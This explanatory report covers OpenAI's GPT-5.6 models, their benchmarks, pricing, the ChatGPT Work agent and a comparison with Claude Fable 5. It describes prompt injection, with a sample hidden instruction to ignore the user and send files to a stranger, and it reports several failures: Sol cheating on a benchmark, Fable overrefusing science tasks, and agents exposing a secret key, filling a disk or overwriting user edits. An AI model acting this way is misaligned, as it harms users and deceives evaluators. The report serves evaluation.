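| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Complete command-line jobs | 88.8% | 87.4% | 84.7% | 85.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a computer through its screen | 62.6% | 50.2% | 45.6% | 47.5% |
| MRCR v2, 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | Find one of eight similar items in a very long conversation | 91.5% | 89.6% | 41.3% | 81.5% |

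On SWE-Bench Pro, Luna came within two points of Sol at a fifth of the price per token. On OSWorld, Luna was 17 points behind Sol, and Terra did not do much better.

Luna struggled most on the last test, MRCR. In this test, a long conversation contains several nearly identical requests, and the model must reproduce its answer to a particular one, such as the third poem on the same subject. Luna got less than half of Sol's score and did far worse than the older GPT-5.5. Developers can give Luna several hundred thousand tokens, but they can't rely on it to pick out the right passage.

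Luna can handle some tasks involving long texts. On GraphWalks, a test in which the model follows connections through a large network described in text, OpenAI reported 81.3% for Luna and 76.9% for Terra at 256,000 tokens. At a million tokens, Luna scored 51.2% and Terra 71.2%.

### Which subscribers got which model?

In ChatGPT, access depended on the user's plan. Plus and Pro are paid plans for individuals, and Business and Enterprise are for organizations. This was the arrangement at the public launch on 9 July:

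| Plan | Ordinary chat | ChatGPT Work and Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Free and Go | No GPT-5.6 model until August | Terra |
| Plus and Business | Sol | Sol, Terra and Luna; ultra in Codex only |
| Pro and Enterprise | Sol and Sol Pro | Sol, Terra and Luna; ultra in both |

Everyone with GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT Work or Codex, including people on free accounts, could turn on "max" effort. In ordinary chat, paying users could use Sol by choosing medium effort or higher.

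### Prices

Developers pay separately for input and output tokens. Reasoning counts as output, even when the user never sees it. OpenAI cut the prices of Terra and Luna on 30 July and the price of Sol on 21 August. The table gives input and output prices per million tokens, then the cost of a task with 200,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens.

| Model | Launch price | Price after the cut | Example task at launch | Example task after the cut |
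|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | $5 / $30 | $4 / $20 | $1.60 | $1.20 |
| Terra | $2.50 / $15 | $2 / $12 | $0.80 | $0.64 |
| Luna | $1 / $6 | $0.20 / $1.20 | $0.32 | $0.06 |

For Sol at launch, the input cost $1 (0.2 million tokens at $5 per million) and the output cost $0.60 (0.02 million at $30).

If a request to Sol contains more than 272,000 input tokens, OpenAI doubles the input price and raises the output price by half for the whole request. At the August price, a prompt of 272,000 tokens costs about $1.09 and one of 273,000 costs about $2.18. Since 30 July, developers have also been able to pay double for Fast mode, which runs Sol up to 2.5 times as fast.

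#### Why did OpenAI cut prices so soon?

Price cuts often come months after a launch, as Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) noted, but the first cuts to GPT-5.6 came after three weeks. OpenAI attributed them to efficiency. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) says Sol rewrote some of the low-level code that runs the models on OpenAI's chips, which helped reduce the cost of serving them by 20%. Sol also improved a small helper model that predicts the next few tokens for the main model to check, which made generating text over 15% more efficient.

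Those two gains are too small to explain an 80% cut in the price of Luna. OpenAI also credited better distribution of work across its machines but gave no figure. Competition probably contributed too. Axios pointed to pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the August price cut as a promotion running at least through 21 November. Subscription fees did not change. Outlook Business, citing Reuters, reported that OpenAI would also apply the Sol discount to credits for ChatGPT Work and Codex, so subscribers could do more with the same plan.

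GPT-6 Sol and Luna were soon priced below even these reduced rates. Franzen lists GPT-6 Sol at $2 for input and $10 for output in September, and GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50.

#### Why the price per token can mislead

A model that needs fewer tokens can be cheaper to use than its price per token suggests. In its August guide, OpenAI compared Luna with GPT-5.5 on BrowseComp, the web search test, with both models at "xhigh" effort. Luna scored 84.04% for $1.33, and GPT-5.5 scored 84.36% for $33.27. GPT-5.5 cost 25 times as much, although its input price was only five times Luna's.

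OpenAI had made a much weaker claim in its launch post. Discussing BrowseComp and OSWorld, it wrote that Luna nearly matched GPT-5.5's best performance at "less than half the estimated cost". Both statements can be true, but they suggest very different savings, and the guide does not explain the difference. Companies would get a better estimate by measuring the cost on their own work.

### Prompt caching

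An agent may send dozens of requests during one task. Each request repeats the same instructions, tool descriptions and earlier results, and reprocessing them each time is expensive. Prompt caching stores the computation for the beginning of a prompt so that later requests can reuse it.

The repeated part has to match exactly and come first, so Codex and ChatGPT Work add new messages and results at the end of the history and always list their tools in the same order.

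For GPT-5.6 and later models, OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store a prompt (a cache write) and a tenth of the normal price to reuse it (a cache read). Suppose a developer makes ten calls to Sol at the launch price, each with the same 200,000-token prompt:

- Without caching, each call costs $1 in input, so ten cost $10.
- With caching, the first call costs $1.25 and the other nine cost $0.10 each, for a total of $2.15.

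Caching lowers the cost of reusing a prompt but doesn't change the cost of the model's answers. If a prompt costs $1 to send without caching, sending it twice costs $1.35 with caching instead of $2. Caching a prompt that is never reused costs 25% more than sending it uncached. The saved prompt lasts at least 30 minutes, so calls that are hours apart may not benefit.

OpenAI can cache prompts automatically, or developers can mark where the reusable part ends. Ploy, a startup in the August guide, marked a 29,000-token prompt that its agents shared and also sorted requests by workspace. It reported 28% less uncached input, a much smaller saving than in the example above, where every call repeats the whole prompt.

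### Max, pro mode and ultra

GPT-5.6 has several ways to use more computation on a problem. One is the "max" setting, which gives a single agent more time than "xhigh" to explore alternatives, check its work and revise its approach. OpenAI advises developers to reserve "max" for the hardest tasks and to compare its results with those at "xhigh" before paying for it.

A lower effort setting is sometimes enough. The API defaults to "medium", and OpenAI recommends that developers moving from GPT-5.5 test their current setting and the one below it. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, Sol at "low" outperformed GPT-5.5 at "high".

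In pro mode, the model does more work on a request before it returns a single answer. Developers can use pro mode with any of the three models and at any effort level. The price per token is the same, but the extra work uses more tokens and takes longer.

In ultra, a main agent assigns parts of the job to other agents that work at the same time, then combines their results. Developers can build something similar in the API with Multi-agent, which OpenAI launched in beta.

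Ultra, which uses four agents instead of one, raised Sol's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by about three points, so Sol failed about 28% fewer tasks. On SEC-Bench Pro, which tests whether a model can demonstrate flaws in complex software, Sol's score rose from 71.2% to 74.3%. The time savings are less certain because OpenAI estimated them by simulation and warned that real times could vary substantially.

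The cost is harder to estimate because it depends on how the agents divide the work. If each of four agents used as many tokens as one agent working alone, the $1.60 task would cost $6.40. That is a lot to pay for a gain of about three percentage points, unless a failure would be expensive or the user is in a hurry. OpenAI recommends Multi-agent for tasks that split cleanly into independent parts. If every step depends on the one before it, the extra agents have little to do.

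### Programmatic Tool Calling

Normally, when a model uses a tool such as a search engine or a database, it reads the result and then decides what to do next. This gets expensive when the results are long and mostly irrelevant.

Programmatic Tool Calling, an API feature, lets GPT-5.6 write a short JavaScript program that calls tools and processes what they return. For example, an agent looking for certain transactions in 100 financial filings can write a program that fetches the filings, filters them by date and returns only the relevant entries, so the model doesn't have to read the rest. Rogo, a company that makes AI tools for finance, told OpenAI that the feature cut its input tokens by 21% without lowering quality.

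It is a poor choice when one tool call is enough, when a person has to approve an action, or when each result could change the model's next decision. OpenAI also warns developers to check the final answer as well as the program's output, because the model may omit some of the information even when the program returns the right records.

Another change to the API lets the model keep its earlier reasoning as a conversation continues. OpenAI tried this on ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract reasoning, together with a feature that compresses long histories. Sol's score rose from 13.3% with the standard setup to 38.3% with both features on, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. The software around a model can therefore matter more than the choice between Sol and Terra.

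### The August versions

In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant, which had handled quick everyday questions, with versions of Sol and Luna for ordinary chats. Plus and Pro subscribers got Sol, and Free and Go users got Luna.

OpenAI optimized the new Sol for everyday conversation, so it kept the model out of Codex and ChatGPT Work. According to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), the new Sol gives more direct answers, uses less formatting and is more likely to correct a user when agreeing would not help. Paying users also got a slider for reasoning effort, with settings that Android Authority lists as Instant, Medium, High, Extra High and Pro. Previously, quick answers and deeper reasoning came from different models, which could differ in tone.

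The main improvement was in accuracy. On difficult financial, medical and legal questions, the new Sol gave 68% fewer answers with at least one factual error than GPT-5.5 Instant, and the new Luna gave 62% fewer. OpenAI found a smaller reduction for Luna, roughly 30%, on two other sets of prompts, including conversations in which users had reported mistakes. An AI model with web access graded the answers, and OpenAI chose prompts likely to cause errors, so the figures do not measure how often ChatGPT is wrong in normal use. Because the comparison is with GPT-5.5 Instant, they also do not show whether the August Sol is more accurate than the July one.

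In simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of the new Sol's replies complied with OpenAI's policies, down from 96.7% for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant. Sol also did worse on requests for gore and forbidden sexual content. OpenAI built these tests from cases that its models already handled badly. But when it tried the new model with real users, it saw no increase in harmful replies about self-harm. It said it would keep investigating the difference.

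## What is ChatGPT Work, and what does GPT-5.6 do in it?

ChatGPT Work is an agent inside ChatGPT for longer office tasks, such as turning a month of customer messages into a report. OpenAI launched it on 9 July 2026, the same day it publicly released GPT-5.6, the model that ran it. GPT-5.6 reads the material, plans the steps, operates the tools and writes the result. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), the agent can work on a project for hours and produce documents, spreadsheets, presentations and simple web apps.

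### How Work differs from ordinary ChatGPT and Codex

In Work, the user sets a goal and the agent carries out a series of steps toward it, whereas in an ordinary chat the user reads each reply and decides what to ask next. Codex does the same for software and works directly with code and programmers' tools. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Work. A More Capable ChatGPT for Education* recommends Work for most teachers and staff who have longer tasks, and Codex for technology teams.

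OpenAI built Work with Codex technology, so the two have a lot in common technically. By July, more than 5 million people were using Codex every week, over a million of them for work outside software development.

The launch also changed several older products, as OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* (2026), a set of release notes, describes:

- The Codex app became the new ChatGPT desktop app, which has Chat, Work and Codex in one place. The previous desktop app stayed available as ChatGPT Classic, without the new agents.
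- OpenAI scheduled Atlas, its web browser, to stop working on 9 August. A browser inside the desktop app and an extension for Chrome took over its functions.
- A Plugin Directory replaced the App Directory, where users had connected ChatGPT to other services. Existing connections kept working.

Tasks in Atlas's Agent Mode tended to stop after a few minutes, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026). OpenAI presented Work as the solution. OpenAI already had another long-running agent for offices, announced in April in *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026). A team builds a workspace agent once and shares it, while anyone can give Work a new task without building anything.

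### One task from start to finish

Suppose a product manager wants a presentation on last month's customer complaints. The complaints are in Slack, the interview notes are in Notion, the sales figures are on Google Drive and the company's slide template is in Microsoft 365.

The manager first connects these services through plugins. According to OpenAI's *Plugins and skills*, the Slack plugin can find conversations, summarize them and draft messages, and the Notion plugin can find, create and update pages. In each connected service, Work can reach only what the employer's settings and the manager's own account allow.

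The manager then describes the presentation, its audience and the sources to use. Work proposes a plan, points out missing information and asks questions before it starts. It can choose the right plugin itself, or the manager can choose one by typing "@" and the name of an app.

In the desktop app, Work can use an application that has no plugin by operating it through the screen. GPT-5.6 clicks, types and moves files as a person would, which OpenAI calls Computer Use. On the web, Work can use only uploaded files, websites and connected services, so it can't open a spreadsheet saved on the manager's laptop.

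While Work is running, the manager can watch its progress, answer questions or change the instructions, including from a phone. Work should pause for approval before important actions, such as sending the finished slides to a client.

The result is an editable presentation, along with any open questions and decisions that still need a person. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 is much better than GPT-5.5 at following a template, including its layouts, colors and recurring elements. It published one example of its own choosing, in which GPT-5.5 left out parts of the master slide and GPT-5.6 kept them. OpenAI warns in its notes on ChatGPT for PowerPoint, a related product, that template matching may still need review.

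The manager can also turn the job into a Scheduled Task, which repeats at set times or in response to an event, such as new feedback arriving. Work can also publish the findings as a web page and update it later, using a feature called Sites.

### Which plans included Work?

Free and Go users got only Terra in Work, while people on higher plans had all three models. Only Pro and Enterprise users got Ultra.

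Free and Go users also had to install the desktop app, because Work on the web and on phones required a higher plan. Pro, Enterprise and Edu customers got the web and phone versions first, and Plus and Business customers got them over the next few days. Work was off for Enterprise and Edu organizations during a two-week preview, then turned on automatically unless an administrator opted out.

Work shares a usage allowance with Codex. Complex tasks use more of it than simple ones, so subscribers can't easily predict how many tasks their plan will cover.

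### How well does GPT-5.6 do office work?

OpenAI's main evidence of how well Sol uses a computer is Sol's score of 62.6% on OSWorld 2.0. The share of tasks Sol completed was far lower.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a paper by the research group XLANG Lab and collaborators, describes 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. To file an expense claim in one task, the agent must follow a guide, find the right amounts in messy receipts, match them to bank records, look up employee details in an old report and respond to an email that arrives halfway through. Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average, and an agent earns partial credit for each one it passes.

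The benchmark therefore produces both an average partial-credit score and the share of tasks in which the agent passed every checkpoint. OpenAI published only the first for Sol, as the benchmark tracker Steel points out. Snorkel AI, which helped create the benchmark, publishes both on its *Computer Use* leaderboard. In Snorkel's run, Sol earned 62.72% partial credit but finished only 27.34% of the tasks, or roughly 30 of the 108.

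That was still a large improvement on the results in the original paper, where GPT-5.5 finished 13% of tasks and the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, finished 20.6%. OpenAI also reported that Sol used 85% fewer output tokens than Opus 4.8. Newer models have overtaken Sol. Snorkel lists Claude Opus 5 at 44.33% of tasks finished, and Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* lists GPT-6 Astra at 72.6% in partial credit.

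The value of a half-finished task to an office worker depends on the task. One wrong chart in a presentation is easy to fix if someone notices it, but an expense claim with one wrong account number may be useless.

The paper also gives a reason to be careful with OpenAI's claim that Work can continue for hours. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 finished 20% to 24% of the tasks that took people less than 45 minutes, but none of those that took more than 163 minutes. The agents could usually operate the software, but they failed because they forgot requirements, missed new information, guessed when they should have asked the user, or did not check their work. Sol may have these weaknesses to a lesser degree, but the paper has no results for it.

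#### The consulting test

OpenAI also tested the models on management consulting tasks. Sol scored 43.2%, Terra 37.2%, and Luna, the cheapest GPT-5.6 model, 35.4%. GPT-5.5, the previous generation, scored 31.3%.

The test is internal to OpenAI, and the launch post does not include sample tasks or explain the grading. A score of 43.2% could mean that Sol did 43% of the jobs well enough for a client, or that it met 43% of a long list of requirements. The test is useful for comparing OpenAI's models with one another, but it is weak evidence of whether a consultant could rely on their work.

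#### What the scores leave out

Benchmark scores can understate an agent's ability. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 recorded failures from five older tests, including a version of the first OSWorld, and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong, either because the grading software rejected a valid answer or because the task was impossible. The study did not examine recorded successes, so agents could be wrongly passed just as often. OSWorld 2.0 was not among the five tests, and its creators had people and AI agents try the tasks to catch such problems.

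An agent can also score well on a task while causing damage. OSWorld 2.0 checked some tasks for harmful side effects and found an agent that uploaded a project but exposed a secret access key in one of the files. Another agent saw that the computer had about 398 MB of free space and downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway, which filled the disk.

The tests also mostly measure an agent working alone. A user of Work can correct the plan or reject a bad draft, so the final result may be better than the scores indicate. But that supervision takes time, and none of these scores subtract it from the time saved.

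#### Reviews and customer accounts

For TechRadar's *I gave ChatGPT’s new Work mode my most annoying life-admin tasks*, the journalist Graham Barlow tried Work at home. It used bookings in his Gmail to plan a holiday within his budget, and built a household budget from bills and bank records. He found it most useful for a weekly family plan, which it updated every Sunday from his calendar and email.

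He mainly complained that gathering the financial data took a long time and that the result was only as good as the data he provided. He also wanted to open the spreadsheets directly in Google Sheets instead of downloading them. The review is one person's favorable account, and he did not compare Work with another agent or report checking every figure.

OpenAI's own examples, which it selected to promote the product, are more dramatic. It says Work cut its finance team's monthly closing and forecasting from days to hours. The software company Zapier told OpenAI that Work had built a system for reviewing thousands of sales leads a month and found seven figures in potential sales.

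### Confirmations and hidden instructions

An agent with access to email and company files can do more harm than a chatbot that only answers questions. It might send a message too early or overwrite a colleague's work. It might also obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in something it reads, which is called prompt injection. For example, a web page could contain an instruction to ignore the user and send private files to a stranger.

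OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to follow a written policy on which actions need the user's confirmation. The company can change the policy without retraining the model, and developers using the API can write their own. The table shows results from OpenAI's July system card; a perfect score is 1.

| Test | Sol | Terra | Luna | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming financial transactions | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
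| Confirming high-stakes messages | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| General confirmations | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Resisting hidden instructions in connected apps | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Resisting hidden instructions in search and function calls | 0.910 | 0.946 | 0.897 | Not reported |
| Not overwriting the user's changes | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Not overwriting changes and completing the task | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.44 |

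GPT-5.6 was about as good as GPT-5.5 at asking for confirmation. It did best where a mistake could be most expensive, but its score of 0.98 for payments is still worrying if an agent makes hundreds of them.

The near-perfect scores on hidden instructions are for known attacks through connected apps. When OpenAI used stronger attacks through search and function calls (requests the model makes to other software), Sol's score fell to 0.910. This was well above GPT-5.4's 0.697 on the same test, but Sol was still vulnerable to some attacks. Luna, the cheapest model, was the weakest of the three.

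On 3 August, OpenAI added results from GPT-Red, an AI model it trained to invent new attacks. According to Tabbit's summary of the results for Terra, 3.32% of GPT-Red's attempts to plant instructions through outside tools succeeded, or about one in 30. At that rate, an attacker who can keep trying may eventually succeed.

Sol was slightly worse than GPT-5.5 at preserving a user's changes. OpenAI had given earlier models extra written warnings, but relied on training instead for GPT-5.6 so that the model could work more independently. The tests put a user's changes where the agent might overwrite them, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be lower. It is still sensible to keep copies of shared files that Work is allowed to edit.

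Work also has protections outside the model. Auto-review uses another AI model to check important actions in connected services before they happen, mainly to prevent leaks of sensitive information. OpenAI's launch post includes no figures on how well Auto-review works. Administrators can also restrict which services Work connects to and what it can do in them.

### Adoption, complaints and changes since July

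Use of Work and Codex grew quickly. On 21 July, Bloomberg reported that the two products together had 10 million users, nearly twice as many as at the start of the month, according to InternetUA's *Кількість користувачів агентів OpenAI сягнула 10 мільйонів після запуску ChatGPT Work* (2026). By 29 September they had more than 35 million weekly users, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). That was about 3% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. OpenAI combined the two products in these figures, so it is unclear how many people used Work itself.

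Early users found the choice of products and models confusing. The newsletter 100 School reported that Peter Yang, who tested the releases for a day, praised GPT-5.6's persistence but asked how Work differed from Codex, why some things were chats and others tasks, and when to use Sol, Terra or Luna. A week after launch, OpenAI reorganized the desktop app so that users chose first between ChatGPT and Codex, then between Chat and Work within ChatGPT. This made the products easier to tell apart, but users still had to choose a model and effort level.

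On 23 July, OpenAI began letting Business users start and direct tasks by voice in the desktop app. In August, it introduced Computer History, an optional Mac feature that records what a user does in selected apps and websites so that ChatGPT can refer to it later. The feature does not take screenshots, and in Business workspaces both an administrator and the user have to turn it on. OpenAI then added a plugin for Apple Messages, which by default asks the user to approve each message and its recipients.

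At its developer conference on 29 September, OpenAI announced agents that take on ongoing responsibilities, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Its *ChatGPT Work* page now describes the product as "Powered by GPT‑6".

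## Was GPT-5.6 better than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5?

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 were about equally capable overall in July 2026, but Sol was much cheaper. Each did better than the other on some tests of programming and professional work. Fable's safeguards kept it from answering many scientific questions, which lowered some of its scores and makes the comparison harder.

Fable 5 is the more heavily safeguarded version of Mythos 5. Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answers in Fable's place when Anthropic's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy Fable's abilities.

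The table shows results from OpenAI's launch post. Three of the tests come from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The company disclosed in *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) that it helped OpenAI evaluate GPT-5.6 before the release.

| Test | What it measures | Sol | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | Long professional tasks in 55 fields | 52.7% | 40.5% |
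| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index | Programming with a coding tool | 80 | 77.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software projects | 64.6% | 80% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A mix of agent tasks, programming, science and general ability | 58.9 | 59.9 |
| GDPval-AA | Tasks from paid occupations | 1,748 | 1,760 |
| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science questions | 94.6% | 92.6% |

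### Broad tests of ability

The one-point gap on the Intelligence Index is the best reason to call the models equal. They are also close on GDPval-AA, which uses Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one side will win. Fable's 12-point lead means it would win about 52% of direct comparisons with Sol.

GPQA Diamond has become too easy to separate the leading models. All nine models in OpenAI's table scored between 92% and 94.6%. FrontierMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems, still shows differences. Sol scored 89% on the first three tiers, two points above the best Claude model, but 83% on the fourth and hardest tier, where the best Claude model scored 87.8%.

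OpenAI did not list Fable in its tests of computer use and web search, but on BrowseComp it listed Mythos 5, which scored 88%, compared with 90.4% for Sol as a single agent.

### Long professional tasks

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 1,490 tasks built from projects that professionals had already finished. Software checks each agent's result against a reference answer or a set of rules. One task is to simulate plastic flowing into a mold, and another is to turn a company's annual report into structured financial data. The team, led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, publishes only about a tenth of the tasks so that developers can't train their models on the rest.

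OpenAI's post gives two scores for Sol on this test, 53.6 in the text and 52.7% in the results table. The higher one is Sol's score on the public leaderboard at "xhigh" effort, according to Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the center that co-leads the project. OpenAI did not explain the lower one. It may come from a separate run or another effort setting, because the table also differs slightly from the leaderboard for Terra, Luna and GPT-5.5, sometimes in the opposite direction. Sol leads Fable by 13.1 points with the higher score and 12.2 with the lower, so the discrepancy makes little difference to the comparison.

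Fable's score of 40.5% is a bigger problem because evaluators reported that the model refused about 35% of the tasks, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Fable flagged science questions as "cybersecurity or biology" and switched to Opus 4.8 mid-task. Anthropic had said its safeguards took effect in less than 5% of sessions, but scientific and medical tasks are much more common in the exam than in most people's conversations.

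Opus 4.8 scored 45.2% when it did the whole exam itself, almost five points more than Fable. Anthropic's weaker model is unlikely to be better at this work, so the refusals and mid-task switches probably lowered Fable's score.

A later run narrowed the gap. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* leaderboard, Sol scored 53.6% and Fable 48.7%, including partial credit. Sol fully completed 30.6% of the tasks and Fable 25.7%. Fable's first run had reached 22.0%, according to The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*. Snorkel warns that even the later result may understate Fable, because Anthropic may not have served the model at its full capability.

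In the group of tasks that agents found hardest, Fable fully completed 7.9% and Sol 5.3%. Those percentages match three and two tasks out of 38, so the difference is one task.

Sol was therefore probably the better choice for this mix of work, but by about five points rather than 13. Sol's own score is also in some doubt. The exam grades the result, not the method, and METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, detected a higher rate of cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

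#### Office projects

Artificial Analysis found a clearer advantage for Fable on AA-Briefcase, a set of realistic office tasks that industry experts designed around complex projects. Fable met 56% of the grading criteria and Sol 42%. For quality of analysis, Fable was rated 1,764 and Sol 1,592, which means Fable would win about 73% of direct comparisons.

Sol had the highest rating of any model for presentation. Its slides and spreadsheets looked better than Fable's, but their contents were weaker. This is risky in an office because a polished document can make people less likely to check the analysis.

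The recruiting and AI data company Mercor tests agents on investment banking, corporate law and management consulting. Its *Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 land on APEX* reports that Sol came close to the best models' accuracy with about half the tokens. Sol earned 49.8 points per million tokens, compared with 31.6 for Fable. This measures efficiency, so it doesn't mean that Sol's finished work was better.

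### Programming

The Coding Agent Index combines three tests: Terminal-Bench, DeepSWE (long engineering jobs in real codebases) and SWE-Atlas-QnA (questions about software). Sol came first in all three, tying with xAI's Grok 4.5 on SWE-Atlas-QnA. Even Terra, at 77.4, finished just above Fable.

Artificial Analysis ran Sol in OpenAI's Codex and Fable in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each tool is a harness, software that gives the model instructions and access to files and commands, and determines what it remembers. The index therefore compares two products, which is useful to someone choosing between them, but it can't separate the quality of the model from that of its harness.

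GPT-5.5 scored 85.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in OpenAI's table but only about 81% to 83% with the harness Anthropic used for its own models, according to R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026). That difference is larger than Sol's 0.8-point lead over the best Claude model in OpenAI's table.

#### The dispute over SWE-Bench Pro

Fable's largest win was on SWE-Bench Pro, where it beat Sol by 15.4 points. Opus 4.8 also beat Sol, with 69.2%. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests for AI, built the benchmark from changes that programmers had made to real software. The public version has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. A model reads a description of a change and writes the code, and hidden tests then check whether the new feature works and the old ones still do.

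OpenAI had encouraged other developers to use SWE-Bench Pro after finding serious problems with an older test, SWE-bench Verified. It withdrew that recommendation on 8 July, the day before it launched GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken.

An automated filter first picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then examined each one, with a researcher making the final decision, and judged 200 to be broken. Five experienced software engineers also reviewed each suspicious task, and this second review put the number at 249. They found four kinds of flaws:

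- Tests that demand a particular way of writing the code, so they reject other correct solutions.
- Descriptions that leave out something the hidden tests require.
- Descriptions that point the model toward the wrong behavior.
- Tests that check too little, so an incomplete solution can pass.

The last flaw makes a task easier, while the other three can make a model fail unfairly. The engineers found weak tests more often than the AI agents did, and weak tests were the engineers' most common complaint about 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks.

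#### Could broken tasks explain a 15-point gap?

The flawed tasks could account for Fable's lead, but only if they heavily favored Fable. Fable passed about 585 tasks (80%) and Sol about 472 (64.6%), a difference of 113. Both models faced the same flawed tasks. If they did equally well on those, Fable's entire lead came from the sound tasks, and removing the flawed ones would increase it to between 21 and 23 percentage points.

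The gap would disappear only if Fable had passed 113 more of the broken tasks than Sol did. That would be a lead of 45 to 57 percentage points on those tasks, depending on which count of broken tasks is right.

If the engineers' count is right, only 482 tasks are sound, so at least 103 of Fable's 585 passes were on broken tasks. Some of these could be incomplete solutions that passed weak tests. Fable may also have been better at guessing requirements that the description left out, which is a useful skill for a programmer but not quite what the benchmark is meant to measure.

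Alternatively, Fable may have had access to the answers. Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The Decoder's summary does not name Fable as one of those models.

OpenAI could test its argument by comparing Sol and Fable on the sound tasks alone, but its audit does not include that comparison. The audit could also be biased, because its filter examined models' failed attempts. If most of those came from OpenAI's own models, the filter would have been more likely to detect flaws in the tasks those models failed.

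The programmer Simon Willison wrote that Sol's poor result "may help explain" why OpenAI published the audit when it did. This is a fair point about motive, but OpenAI included the result in its launch table, and the review was serious, with five engineers assigned to each task.

Other programming tests suggest that 15 points overstates the difference. Sol is slightly ahead on the Coding Agent Index, and the two almost tied on Terminal-Bench 3.0, where Sol scored 34.6% and Fable scored 34.1%. Fable had a modest lead in September results from the team behind Ruby on Rails, a popular tool for building web applications. It succeeded in 57 of 63 attempts, or 90%, compared with 84% for Sol (Ruby on Rails, 2026). Fable may well have been better at changing existing software, but the size of its advantage is unknown.

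### Tests that Fable would not take

OpenAI left Fable out of GeneBench Pro, a test of long analyses in genetics and biology, because Fable refused most of the questions. Sol scored 28.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 16%. Fable also refused nearly all the biology and cybersecurity questions from Vals AI, a testing company.

How to count a refusal depends on the purpose of the comparison. A biologist choosing a model in July should have counted it as a failure, because a model that won't answer is no help. Someone asking which company had built the more capable model should have left out the refused questions or used results from Mythos 5, which has some of the safeguards removed.

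Anthropic said from the start that it had made the biology safeguards too broad so that it could release Fable sooner. It has since changed them in a way that "substantially reduces false positives", according to its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. Fable's earliest scores on scientific tasks may therefore not reflect what later users experienced.

### Cost

According to OpenAI's launch post, Sol cost roughly half as much as Fable on the Intelligence Index. The gap was larger in Artificial Analysis' independent tests. At "max" effort, an average task cost $1.04 with Sol, 38% of the $2.75 it cost with Fable, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matches Fable 5 on aggregated benchmarks*.

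Lower prices explain only part of the saving. Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Fable, while Sol's launch prices were $5 and $30. With the same number of tokens, Sol would have cost 50% to 60% as much as Fable. It actually cost less than that, so it probably also used fewer tokens. After OpenAI's August price cut, both of Sol's prices were 40% of Fable's.

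The saving varied with the work:

| Test | Sol's cost | Fable 5's cost | Saving with Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, per task | $1.04 | $2.75 | 62% |
| Coding Agent Index, per task | Not reported | Not reported | About 40% |
| Agents' Last Exam, whole test | $772 | $4,340 | 82% |

The figures for Agents' Last Exam are Snorkel's estimates from the later run. Luna fully completed 30.3% of the tasks, almost as many as Sol and more than Fable, at an estimated cost of only $235. For a company with thousands of similar jobs, Luna could have been a better choice than either flagship.

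### Speed

OpenAI's claim that Sol finished Intelligence Index tasks in 61% less time has weaker support. OpenAI simulated the times from how its models behaved in normal service, as it did for its ultra estimates, and did not time both models on the same live requests.

According to a footnote in the launch post, OpenAI calculated the time at "fast API speeds" and the cost at regular prices, so a customer might not get both the speed and the savings. Paying double for Fast mode, for example, would cancel out a 50% saving.

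Independent measurements of speed are mixed. On Agents' Last Exam, the test that OpenAI promoted most heavily, Fable took 70 hours in total and Sol took 94 hours and 39 minutes, although switches to Opus 4.8 could have affected Fable's time. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs GPT-5.6 Sol* covers Fable's successor and finds only a small difference in output speed. At the fastest settings it lists for each model, Sol produced 75 tokens per second and Fable 5.1 produced 66.

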